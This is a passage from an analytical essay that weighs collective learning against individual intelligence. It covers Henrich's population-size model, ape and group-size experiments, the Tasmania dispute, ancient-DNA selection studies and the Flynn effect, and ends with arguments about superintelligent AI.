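If the number of learners drops from 4,000 to 1,000, the easier skill still improves, though more slowly, but the harder one starts to decay because it needs about 1,674 learners to be maintained. So a society that shrinks or loses touch with its neighbours could forget its most difficult crafts while still getting better at simple ones, without anyone becoming less intelligent.

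Adding learners has diminishing returns in this formula. Going from 1,000 learners to 10,000 adds 2.3b to each generation's progress, and it takes another 90,000 learners to add the same amount again. Better copying can help more than extra people. For example, a teaching method that cut the copying loss from 8b to 7b would help as much as multiplying the number of learners by 2.7. A wide spread of results also helps, because it gives the next generation more good examples to choose from, so a group whose members all made the same mistakes would improve slowly.

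N is the number of people who learn a skill from one another. It can be far smaller than the population if men and women do different work, or larger than a single tribe if neighbouring tribes meet often.

### Toddlers and apes

If humans were simply more intelligent generally, small children should do better than apes on most kinds of problem. Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this by giving the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze, understanding a gesture or copying a solution.

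On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of trials right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and both kinds of ape about 35%. Herrmann thinks people need these social skills to acquire mathematics and language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. If so, the advantage in learning from others comes early, and much of people's other mental advantages over apes follows from it.

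The children were too young for school, so formal education can't explain their lead. But they were at the beginning of their mental development, while many of the chimpanzees were fully grown. Human adults are vastly better than chimpanzees at physical problems. That later gap could come from what children learn from other people, from a brain that keeps maturing for two more decades, or from both. Testing toddlers can't show which explanation is right. The experimenters were also human, which may have made the social tasks easier for the children.

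### Groups in the laboratory

Experiments can vary the size of a group while keeping its members' ability roughly the same. The best known is described in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (Derex and colleagues, 2013). According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, 366 male students played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The game first showed them how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, which earned more but was easier to get wrong. Players could then see how well others in their group were doing and choose whom to copy.

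Small groups were much more likely to fall back on the arrowhead and permanently lose the ability to make the net. Larger groups more often kept both tools and more often improved them. This is close to what Henrich's formula predicts, even though the players did not always copy the best person. However, Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. The result almost certainly depends heavily on how one measures a group's performance, since two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same data.

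Other experiments passed a task down a chain of participants standing in for generations. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, had 80 people solve jigsaw puzzles, with either one or three people in each generation. The larger groups made more progress over the generations. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe a study they ran with two colleagues, in which people learned to tie climbing knots or reproduce a picture with photo-editing software. The groups were the same size, but some participants could learn from more members of the previous generation. By the last generation, the worst performer with many teachers was better than the best performer with few.

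*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports a contrary result from an experiment with paper aeroplanes. When participants saw the work of two or four predecessors, their planes did not fly any farther over the generations. Those who saw only one predecessor's work did improve, by about as much as people working alone. The researchers suspected that seeing several designs at once had overloaded the participants' working memory. If so, a larger population helps only when its members can take in and sort through what it offers, which takes mental ability.

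An hour in a laboratory is a poor substitute for the years it takes to learn a craft, so *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2016) cites Bell's study of women in Tonga who were learning a difficult weaving technique. The women's results followed a Gumbel distribution, as the model assumes. Bell also used them to estimate the model's parameters, a and b, and found that the skill could plausibly decay if the teachers were not good enough. The technique had disappeared from Tonga after European contact, and people began to reconstruct it from a tattered piece in a museum. But European contact disrupted much besides teaching, so the disappearance alone is weak support for the model.

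### Toolkits on islands and elsewhere

Islands are good places to test this theory because open water limits how many outsiders people can learn from. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island societies around the time of early European contact, counting the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. As the writer Matt Ridley explains, a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1 and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16.

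Larger populations had more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Malekula had 13 kinds for about 1,100 people, while Hawaii had 71 for about 275,000. A population 250 times larger therefore had between five and six times as many kinds of tool, which is consistent with diminishing returns. The pattern was loose in the middle of the range, where the Trobriand Islands had several times as many people as Tikopia but fewer kinds of tool. The sample was also small, at ten societies, and Hawaii was far larger than any of the others.

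Elsewhere the results are mixed. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Only two, Kline and Boyd's and one on food-producing societies, supported population size. Most of the others favoured environmental risk. Hunters who might starve after one failed hunt have good reason to make elaborate, reliable equipment, however few they are. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) also argues that risk explains hunter-gatherers' tools better than population size does, and that Henrich's mechanism works only assuming implausibly high levels of skill.

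Population size predicts the complexity of tools better among people who grow food. Collard and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 such societies and found that population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the number of parts. Environmental risk explained no further variation. Mark Collard is also one of the theory's critics, so this finding didn't come from someone committed to it. Vaesen and colleagues suspect that larger societies have more complex tools because they have specialists. A full-time blacksmith gets far more practice than someone who also has to farm and build houses. If they are right, collective organisation would still matter more than individual brainpower, but through a different mechanism from the one in Henrich's model.

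Henrich and colleagues reply that most of the negative studies measured the wrong thing. The model is about how many people share knowledge, and a census of one hunter-gatherer group may miss the many neighbours it learns from. For example, one study attributed new types of stone point in prehistoric Texas to environmental risk, but the bow and arrow had reached the region from elsewhere. They add that three of the six negative results came from the same or very similar data, and that a fourth study contained no test. The point about contact is reasonable, and Kline and Boyd had made it years before the critique. It also makes the theory harder to refute, since a supporter can blame almost any negative result on unmeasured contact.

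*Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (2023) still calls the hypothesis "prominent yet highly debated".

### Do people copy the best?

Vaesen and colleagues also attack the model's assumptions. In many small societies children learn mostly from their parents, and in simulations where learners copied only their parents, or only the most common behaviour, a larger population did not lead to greater skill. Henrich's 2004 paper had considered learning from parents. If people copy the best practitioner only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, his formula becomes

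p × [−a + b(0.577 + ln N)]

When p is one half, skill grows or decays half as fast, but the critical population stays the same. The effect disappears only when p is zero, meaning nobody copies anyone more skilled than their parents.

Henrich and colleagues argue that p is rarely zero. They read the fieldwork as showing that people first learn from their families and later learn from someone noticeably better. Among the Khanty of Siberia, fathers teach their sons to make skis, and the sons go on experimenting and borrowing from others. When snowmobiles put too much strain on the traditional sledge, one man built a stronger one using features of Russian horse-drawn sledges, and other communities adopted his design. This is a convincing reply to the simulations, because they cover only the extreme cases.

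Researchers also disagree about what happens once skill starts to decline. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a village that used to net 100 fish a day and now nets 90. The villagers could easily keep using nets, practise more or trade for food, and would have no need to switch to a simpler method. Henrich and colleagues answer that many tools fail all at once. If people forget how to make bowstrings, their bows become useless, and so does everything they know about arrows. Each description fits some tools, so losing skill should lead people to abandon a technology in some cases but not in others.

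### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built his model to explain Tasmania, which rising seas separated from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, and they had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Henrich estimated that 800 to 1,000 Tasmanians could have learned any given skill from one another, after allowing for children, older people and the division of work between men and women.

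Henrich argued that the Tasmanians' ancestors had known more. A site called Rocky Cape had three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 3,000 years later, and bone tools then vanished. Fish bones disappear from the island's record about 3,800 years ago. Over the same period, stone tools became somewhat finer. The formula allows some skills to decline while others improve, as the table shows when the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000. Henrich assumed that Tasmanians had the same mental abilities as everyone else, and rejected an older suggestion that isolation had gradually impaired their minds.

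Some archaeologists argued that Tasmanians had no use for the missing equipment in their cold, maritime climate. Henrich pointed to Tierra del Fuego, which is further from the equator and has a similar climate. People there hunted seals, as the Tasmanians did, but they also had bows, nets, harpoons and sewn clothing. Their population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's, and they kept in touch with groups to the north. He also doubted that the Tasmanians had lost their tools by chance, since they should then have lost simple tools too, and later reinvented some of the useful ones.

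Vaesen and colleagues reply that bone points are the only thing Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. After giving them up, Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which look harder to make. In Henrich's model, the hardest skills should be lost first. The two sides also disagree about the canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy and Henrich describes as crude rafts that women often had to swim beside and pull. The fish bones are doubtful evidence that Tasmanians once fished, because they may have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich had acknowledged this, and said it would only mean that Tasmanians had never developed fishing.

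Bone tools may have been important for making warm clothing, so losing them could have meant losing that clothing too. But nobody has measured a or b for Tasmanian bone points or baskets, so we can't check which was harder to copy in the model's sense. Read (2012), in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, concluded that the Tasmanian evidence does not support the model. Henrich and colleagues now say that little in the theory depends on this one case. The Tasmanian case is more useful for illustrating how a society could lose skills than for showing that one did.

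### What individual ability contributes

Henrich's model can't show that individual ability is unimportant, because it gives every group the same ability. Ability can still affect the results through a and b, which Henrich notes depend partly on how people's minds work and partly on the skill. Someone who understands what an expert is doing should lose less in copying, which would lower a and speed up progress in a population of any size. If better learners cut a/b from 8 to 7, about 616 of them could sustain a skill that had needed 1,674 people. The laboratory studies have the same limitation, since they compare groups of similar people, and Muthukrishna himself grants that raw skills vary.

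Comparing humans with apes shows how much the individual brain matters. Apes also learn from one another, and Henrich cites research showing that those with more chances to mix with others outside their close kin have more learned behaviours. But no network of orangutans has produced anything like a Fuegian arrow. Humans must have something extra in their individual brains, even if it is mainly a talent for learning from others rather than for solving problems alone.

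Culture also could not have started without capable brains. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, modelled how brains and learned knowledge might have evolved together. Brains use a lot of energy and make birth more dangerous, so a larger one is an advantage only if it holds enough useful knowledge. Animals that learn from others also face what the researchers call a "bootstrapping problem", because someone has to discover the first things worth copying. In their simulations, knowledge and brain size drove each other rapidly upwards only under narrow conditions. The animals had to copy accurately and have access to others who knew more than they did.

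The human lineage seems to have met those conditions, and its brains more than tripled in size over the last few million years. Knowledge and brainpower grew together for most of that time, so it makes little sense to credit only one. The case for knowledge is much stronger for the last 10,000 years, when people went from stone tools to spacecraft without their brains getting any larger.

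## Whether human cognitive ability has been stable

Brain size is only a rough guide to mental ability. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain size and IQ among living people, so brain size accounts for about 6% of the differences in scores. People's mental ability could therefore have changed after human brains stopped growing. Other evidence comes from the shape of fossil skulls, the timing of inventions, ancient DNA covering roughly the last 10,000 years, and a century of IQ tests.

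### Fossil brains and a long delay

The oldest skulls that most researchers assign to *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old and come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. In *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) reconstructed the outer surface of the brain from the insides of 20 fossil skulls of different ages. The Jebel Irhoud brains were within the size range of people today, but they were longer and flatter. Brains then gradually became rounder, and only fossils less than about 35,000 years old have fully modern shapes. Most of the rounding came from the parietal lobes, at the upper back of the brain, and the cerebellum. Neanderthal brains were as large as ours but stayed long and low.

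Nobody knows whether a rounder brain works better, since a brain's outer surface reveals little about its wiring. Researchers also disagree about whether brain size has changed recently. DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that brains shrank about 3,000 years ago, perhaps because groups had taken over some of the thinking that individuals once did. Villmoare and Grabowski reanalysed the data a year later and found no such decrease.

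In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, the Harvard geneticist David Reich tells Patel that people with modern skeletons made much the same kind of stone tools as Neanderthals for some 200,000 years. Between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, they began to make beads and draw on walls, and their tools changed faster. An obvious guess is that a single important mutation, perhaps one that allowed complex language, had spread through the population.

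Reich and his colleagues looked for such a mutation in 2016. If one had spread to everybody, all living people would have inherited the stretch of DNA around it from a recent common ancestor. The team found no stretch that nearly everyone inherited from an ancestor who lived in the last 400,000 to 500,000 years. This is good evidence against a single decisive mutation, but many small genetic changes could still have added up to a large one.

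The independent invention of farming is a better reason to think the necessary abilities are old. The ancestors of most people alive today belonged to one population until about 70,000 years ago. Their descendants settled in places as far apart as West Africa, New Guinea and the Americas. Several of these populations invented farming with little or no contact, but none did so until about 12,000 years ago. Either the same mental advance evolved separately in each place at roughly the same time, or all of them had inherited the ability and something else held them back. The second explanation is much simpler. Reich calls the delay "a very long fuse". He says climate scientists attribute its end to an unusually stable climate after the Ice Age, but he still finds the coincidence hard to believe.

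The ability may be much older than 70,000 years. Some peoples of southern and central Africa get much of their ancestry from lineages that separated from the others 200,000 years ago or more, and Reich sees no evidence that any living group lacks a key mutation the rest have. All this shows that people have long been capable enough to farm and build states, though they could have become somewhat more or less capable since then.

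### Natural selection over the last 10,000 years

Until recently, most geneticists thought that natural selection had changed humans very little over this period. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) challenged that view with DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Middle East over the past 18,000 years. Reich, whose laboratory produced the study, says in the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* that the study doubled the amount of published ancient human DNA.

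Migration makes natural selection hard to detect. About 4,500 years ago, herders from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian seas moved into Europe and contributed 40 to 80% of the ancestry of later populations. Their arrival changed the frequency of almost every genetic variant, whether or not it was useful. Someone who simply compared Europeans before and after would mistake many of these changes for natural selection.

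To get around this, Akbari and colleagues measured how closely each person in the sample was related to everyone else, and used those relationships to predict which variants each person would carry. They then tested whether knowing when a person lived improved the prediction. If a variant kept becoming more common in many separate populations, by more than their ancestry could explain, natural selection was the likely reason.

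After the correction, the genetic predictor of height no longer shows a statistically significant change over time, although the uncorrected odds against chance were more than 10^158 to one. The team still found 479 places in the genome where they were at least 99% confident that selection had pushed a variant in one direction, but such selection caused only about 2% of all changes in variant frequency.

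Most of those 479 variants have fairly strong effects, often on immunity. Mental traits depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so the team also used polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up those effects. Researchers estimate these effects in genome-wide association studies, where they look for variants that are slightly more common in people who, for example, do better on intelligence tests.

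The score that predicts intelligence-test results today rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, with a standard error of 0.12. A standard deviation measures how widely people are spread around the average, and on an IQ test it is 15 points. The corresponding scores for household income and years of schooling rose by 1.12 and 0.63 standard deviations. In the interview, Reich rounds the paper's estimate of 0.74 up to about one standard deviation.

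Two further tests showed a trend in the same direction. One ignored the size of each variant's effect and counted only whether it raised or lowered test results. The other checked whether, across the whole genome, variants with larger effects on test results had also come under stronger selection. The trend did not depend on a few unusual genes, since Akbari and colleagues had to remove hundreds of regions of the genome before it lost statistical significance.

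Reich says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that there is "no evidence of natural selection at all" on the intelligence score in the last 2,000 years. Selection was strongest between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, when the score was rising by about two standard deviations per 10,000 years. Two thousand years at that rate would add 0.4 standard deviations, about half of the whole increase.

Reich had instead expected selection to be strongest in recent times. The result also appears to contradict a theory Patel raised. As a society's collective brain grows and each person specialises, individuals might need less intelligence than hunter-gatherers did and could gradually lose some of it. But the score rose fastest when societies were becoming larger and more complex.

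### Why a score is not a trait

Patel describes the rise as moving the median person to about the 85th percentile. That is right for the score, but not for intelligence, because the score predicts intelligence only weakly. Suppose it explains 10% of the variance in IQ among people today. Its correlation with IQ is then the square root of 0.10, or about 0.32. Someone who is one standard deviation above average on the score will on average be only 0.32 standard deviations above average in IQ:

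1 × 0.32 × 15 ≈ 5 IQ points

Using the published figure of 0.74 instead of 1 gives about 3.5 points. A gain of 5 points would move the median person only to about the 62nd percentile. Ten thousand years is about 350 generations, so the average gain per generation would be 0.003 standard deviations of the score, or about a seventieth of an IQ point.

This calculation could be too low, because it includes only the variants in the score. If selection favoured intelligence itself, it would also have changed the frequency of many variants that association studies have not yet found, and the total gain could be several times larger. But the calculation could be too high, or even meaningless, because selection may have targeted something else.

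The score for schooling overlaps with seemingly unrelated traits, including body fat, walking pace and the age at which women have their first child. Reich speculates that the underlying trait could be a willingness to delay gratification, or a tendency to have fewer children and invest more in each. Akbari and colleagues tried to separate the cognitive and non-cognitive parts of the schooling score and found that selection had acted on both about equally. They also found no selection on the genetic predictor of brain volume. People with higher scores may therefore have left more descendants for reasons that had little to do with their ability to solve problems.

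### Can a modern score describe ancient people?

The study's reception was mixed. The New York Times (2026) quoted the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks, who called the study's scale "just astounding", and the geneticist Sasha Gusev, who thought the findings still required "a leap of faith". In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, Hawks is generally supportive of the work but calls the polygenic scores its most controversial part.

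Association studies mostly detect markers, which are variants that people tend to inherit together with the variants that affect a trait. Which variants are inherited together can differ between populations and change over thousands of years. A score based on markers may therefore predict a trait in people living in Britain today but not in people who lived there 5,000 years ago.

Culture creates a second problem. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, argue that a society's accumulated knowledge can hide, reveal or reverse the effect of a gene. For example, a variant that helps children sit still might improve their test results in a country with schools and have no such benefit in a village without them. Nearly all the association studies come from industrial societies, and researchers cannot give intelligence tests to Bronze Age farmers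 to find out whether the same variants had the same effects then.

Gusev's main worry is population stratification, which can make a difference in environment look genetic. In The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings*, he imagines that northern Europeans are taller than southern ones purely because of how they live. An association study would still label any variant that was more common in the north as a "height" variant. Adding up thousands of these variants would show a large genetic difference where none exists. Geneticists made a very similar mistake in real research. For years they believed that Europeans had undergone rapid selection for height, until new analyses in 2019 attributed nearly all of the signal to stratification.

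Family studies can remove most of this error. Siblings share a background, and each inherits one of a parent's two copies of a gene at random, so genetic differences between them are much better evidence of cause and effect. Gusev cites a comparison by Tan and colleagues in which about 60% of the genetic effects on cognitive performance estimated in ordinary studies did not match those estimated in family studies. For height, the figure was about 10%.

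He then calculated average cognitive-performance scores for five modern population groups. The order of the groups changed when he switched from ordinary to family-based estimates, and again when he adjusted a technical setting in the software, so the averages were evidently useless for comparing the groups. The same problem affects a comparison in Reich's interview, in which European hunter-gatherers scored three standard deviations below the modern average while early farmers scored about the same as people today. Reich attributes that jump to migration and does not offer it as proof of selection.

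Akbari and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they look for trends within populations and correct for ancestry. They also repeated the schooling analysis using genetic effects that other researchers had measured in East Asia. The trend was still clear, and environmental differences within Europe are unlikely to have distorted an East Asian study in the same way. Family-based estimates pointed in the same direction, but with much weaker statistical support. These checks make it likely that selection favoured variants associated with more schooling today. The size of any effect on ancient people's abilities is far less certain.

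The study compares people in one part of the world with their own predecessors, so it provides no evidence about differences between groups alive today. The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer makes this objection in *Richard Hanania on Race and Intelligence* (2026), which criticises a writer who had used the study to support claims about race. Hawks reports that Reich's team has since analysed 1,800 ancient genomes from East Asia and found a similar pattern of recent selection, although the smaller sample revealed only about 40 variants.

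### A century of rising and falling test scores

IQ scores have changed far faster over the last century than anything in the ancient DNA. Publishers regularly revise their tests and set the average of the new version at 100. The political scientist James Flynn noticed that people who took an old and a new version usually scored higher on the old one, so earlier generations must have set a lower standard. Americans gained about 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or 3 a decade. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect and have found it in dozens of countries.

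At that pace, the average person of a century ago would score about 70 on today's tests, around the usual threshold for intellectual disability. That can't be a fair description of people of that time, some of whom built the first aeroplanes and power grids. The tests must be measuring something that changed much more than people's general ability to cope with the world.

IQ gains have been larger on some kinds of test than on others. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined results from nearly four million people and found that fluid intelligence rose by about 4 points a decade and crystallised intelligence by only about 2. Flynn found an even larger contrast among American children, who gained about 24 points between 1947 and 2002 on a test of similarities between things, but only 2 to 4 points on vocabulary, arithmetic and general information.

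In the similarities test, a child might be asked what dogs and rabbits have in common. The answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals, but Flynn thought many people in 1900 would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. He concluded that schooling and modern work had taught people to classify things and reason about abstract or imaginary cases, which earlier generations had less reason to do. If he was right, much of the gain in "fluid" intelligence came from the kind of inherited thinking tools that Henrich and Muthukrishna describe, and a test can measure accumulated knowledge even when it doesn't test facts.

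Schooling certainly contributed. Norway raised compulsory education from seven years to nine in the 1950s and 1960s, and districts made the change at different times. Brinch and Galloway used these differences in timing to estimate that each additional year of school raised men's IQ at age 19 by 3.7 points. Better nutrition, less childhood disease, smaller families and greater familiarity with tests may also have helped. Researchers have not agreed on how much each factor contributed, and the mix probably varied by country.

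Scores have since started to fall in several rich countries. Norway again provides the best evidence, because it has tested nearly all young men for military service. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) studied men born between 1962 and 1991 and found that average scores rose until the mid-1970s birth years, then declined.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg compared brothers born in different years and found that the differences in their scores reproduced both the national rise and the national fall. Some people had blamed the fall on immigration, or on less intelligent parents having more children. Both explanations require a change in which families the young men came from, so brothers should still have scored about the same on average. Because brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, the cause must have been something in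 their surroundings. The study doesn't identify it, and the falling scores could reflect changes in schools, in how young people spend their time, or in how well an old test fits their skills.

Genetic change over the same century was tiny by comparison. Reich mentions a 2017 study from Iceland that found a fall of about 0.1 standard deviations in the genetic score for schooling. If that score predicted IQ as well as the one in the earlier calculation, the fall would equal half an IQ point. Even the direction of the change is doubtful, because in the family-based data that Gusev prefers, variants linked to schooling had no clear relationship with the number of children people had, and variants linked to cognitive performance were associated with having slightly more.

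| Change | Approximate effect on average IQ per generation |
|---|---|
| Selection in West Eurasia, averaged over 10,000 years | +0.01 points |
| The same, at its peak 4,000 to 2,000 years ago | +0.03 points |
| Iceland in the twentieth century | −0.1 points |
| Flynn effect | +9 points |

The three genetic figures assume that the score explains 10% of the variance in IQ and that its effects were the same in the past. Even if the figures were ten times larger, they would still be smaller than the Flynn effect.

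### Could changes in ability explain the growth of knowledge?

The timing of the ancient selection doesn't match the growth of knowledge. The selection had faded about 1,600 years before the Scientific Revolution, and knowledge has grown fastest in the last two or three centuries. Farming and large states also arose in the Americas, whose people had been separate from West Eurasians since before the selection began. A genetic change confined to West Eurasia therefore can't have been necessary for farming or large states.

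A small rise in the average can still greatly increase the number of exceptional people. On a normal distribution, about 1.3 people in a thousand have an IQ above 145. If everyone gained 5 points, about 3.8 in a thousand would, nearly three times as many. A gain of 15 points would multiply the original share by about 17. But over the same 10,000 years, the world's population grew more than a thousandfold, from a few million to eight billion. Population growth must have added far more exceptional people than selection did, even on a generous estimate of selection's effect.

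The Flynn effect fits the timing better, but researchers can trace it back only to the early twentieth century, well over a century after the industrial revolution began. It also looks more like a result of growing knowledge than its original cause, since schools, medicine and abstract work all depend on earlier discoveries. It may have helped knowledge grow faster by giving many more people the habits of thought that science requires. Still, knowledge has continued to grow in countries where test scores are falling.

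Test performance has changed a great deal, and inherited ability may have changed somewhat, so it is probably wrong to say that human minds have not changed at all since the Stone Age. There is much stronger support for the narrower claim that inherited ability has changed too little over the last 2,000 years to explain why people now know so much more. But like Henrich's model, in which every group has the same ability, this history can't show that ability is unimportant.

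## The case that greater intelligence would still be decisive

The British mathematician I. J. Good, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom have all compared minds of different ability, including machines that nobody has built, to find out how much ability matters. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He called it the last invention people would need to make, because it could design better machines itself. Even if it could not, the case for greater intelligence would hold if minds much better than the best human ones are possible and could do things that a large number of ordinary minds could not.

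### From chimpanzees to Einstein

People seem to have gained a great deal from a fairly modest change in the brain. A chimpanzee has roughly 28 billion neurons and a human about 86 billion, but their brains have much the same parts. The two lineages separated six or seven million years ago, a short time for evolution. Yet there are now eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, and the chimpanzees' survival depends mostly on what people decide to do. If tripling a primate's brain led to this, another improvement of similar size might have consequences just as large.

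Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein on one scale of intelligence, with the two humans almost at the same point. Many people instead picture a scale that runs from the dullest person to Einstein. Yudkowsky put the two close together because their brains are much the same size and design, whereas a chimpanzee can't be taught algebra. Bostrom used a similar drawing in *Superintelligence*. On Yudkowsky's scale, an AI slightly better than Einstein would have no special significance, and much greater intelligence could be possible.

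Human intelligence evolved among hunter-gatherers, but it also works far outside those conditions. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), the researcher Steven Byrnes quotes Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, who points out that people reached the Moon without evolution first having to weed out the worst rocket engineers for many generations. A better general problem-solver might therefore be better in fields its designers never considered.

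*Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) gives this view some scientific support. Cantlon and Piantadosi think people became unique because the human brain stores more information and passes more of it between memory, attention and learning, not because of one special adaptation such as grammar or an understanding of other minds. Other primates have some success at most of the abilities that researchers have proposed as uniquely human. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one- and two-stage solutions to a puzzle box by watching, but only children aged three and four learned the three-stage solution. The animals could imitate, but the longer sequence was apparently too much for them. So a small increase in capacity can look like a new kind of ability if it is just enough to make a task possible.

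This is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, in which toddlers easily beat chimpanzees on social tasks but only matched them on physical ones. A general increase in capacity should have helped with both, unless its effects appear later in childhood. Cantlon and Piantadosi also make no claim about differences among people, so their theory supports only the part of Yudkowsky's drawing that compares chimpanzees with humans.

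Another problem with the Einstein half is that nobody has a unit for the scale. Einstein and an average person have almost the same number of neurons, but if the scale measures contributions to physics, the average person scores zero, the same as a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky assumes in his drawing that brain design is the right measure, which is reasonable for judging what kinds of mind are possible but not for predicting what they will achieve. The drawing also poses a small problem for his opponents, because if Einstein's advantage was tiny on the full scale and still changed physics, a large advantage could change much more.

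### What exceptional people achieve

Researchers can measure people's ability in childhood and then wait to see what they do. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, has followed more than 5,000 gifted children into adulthood. Most of them took the SAT, an American university entrance test, at 12 or 13. Ordinary school tests are too easy to distinguish among such children, but their SAT scores varied widely.

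In 2008 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,586 people who had tested in the top 1% for mathematical ability. More than 25 years after the test, those with higher scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. This was still true among people with the same level of degree, so doctorates alone didn't explain the difference. The study found no sign of a threshold above which extra ability stops mattering. Some psychologists had argued that there was one, often put at an IQ of about 120.

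A similar programme at Duke University followed 259 children with even rarer ability, about one in 10,000. By age 40, 37% had a doctorate, compared with about 2% of American adults, and 9% had a patent, compared with about 1%.

These children differed from others in more than ability. Many had educated parents who were keen to enter them for a difficult test. A high score at 12 partly reflects mathematics a child has already learned, and Stanley's project helped participants skip ahead in the subject. Early success also leads to better universities and mentors, which could turn a small difference in talent into a large one in results. Comparing people with the same level of degree removes some of these influences, but it doesn't account for ambition, working hours or the quality of the university.

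Competition creates another difficulty. If a gifted chemist patents a compound a month before a rival would have, the chemist's record improves a great deal, but the world gets the compound only a month sooner. The study therefore shows that ability helps predict who will make discoveries, but it can't show how many discoveries would never have happened without the most able people.

An earlier study shows that childhood test scores can miss exceptional talent. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman selected about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs. His team also tested William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whose scores were too low for the study. Both later won the Nobel Prize in physics, while none of the chosen children won a Nobel. The prize is so rare that this is weak evidence about the value of intelligence, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on test scores.

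Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a blog essay from the GPT-4 era, explains how modest differences in ability could lead to large differences in output. Someone doing a complex job divides it into smaller jobs, and then divides those again. If a weak programmer's plan has twice as many steps as necessary, and each step takes twice as long, the whole project takes four times as long. The effect grows with the number of levels. A worker or team that was 20% better at each of ten levels would be about six times better overall:

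1.2^10 ≈ 6.2

The essay illustrates this with a puzzle. Two cyclists 20 miles apart ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet. One can find the length of each of the fly's trips and add up an infinite series. Or one can notice that the cyclists will meet in an hour, so the fly must cover 15 miles. Someone who sees the shortcut needs less time and less mathematics. (According to a well-known story, the mathematician John von Neumann answered instantly and then explained that he had summed the series.)

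The multiplication works only if greater ability helps at every level. Nobody on an assembly line can work faster than the line, and an AI researcher has to wait for a model to train. The essay leaves open whether superintelligent AI would make AI research three times faster or a thousand times faster. That depends on how often human researchers miss breakthroughs they could make with the data they already have.

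Some historical cases suggest that such misses are common. The essay cites Darwin, since evidence of natural selection had been available to everyone for centuries. But Alfred Russel Wallace reached the same theory independently, so Darwin was not indispensable. General relativity is a better example, because physicists had no pressing observations that required it. David Hilbert nearly beat Einstein to the final equations in 1915, but only after hearing Einstein lecture on the problem. Without Einstein, physicists might have waited decades for the theory, and adding thousands of average physicists probably would not have shortened that delay by much.

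### If language made the difference

If people owe their power to language and culture, as Henrich argues, comparing them with chimpanzees tells us much less about the value of intelligence. *How Smart Are Humans?*, an AI Alignment Forum post that its author labels "free speculation", develops this objection. People might have an innate capacity for complex language that other animals lack, and otherwise be only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates, which would roughly fit what we observe. But a species may acquire language only once, in which case AI could not get a second gain of the same size from it. AI might then reach the level of a genius, or somewhat beyond, without becoming incomprehensible to people.

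The author suggests that orangutans with language might eventually outcompete people without it. Evidence about people who grow up without language is very poor. The best-known case is Genie, an American girl who spent her first 13 years in isolation and never fully learned a language. Some researchers estimated that at 14 she had a mental age of between five and eight. But she had also suffered severe abuse and had almost no mental stimulation, so we can't tell how much of this was due to her lack of language.

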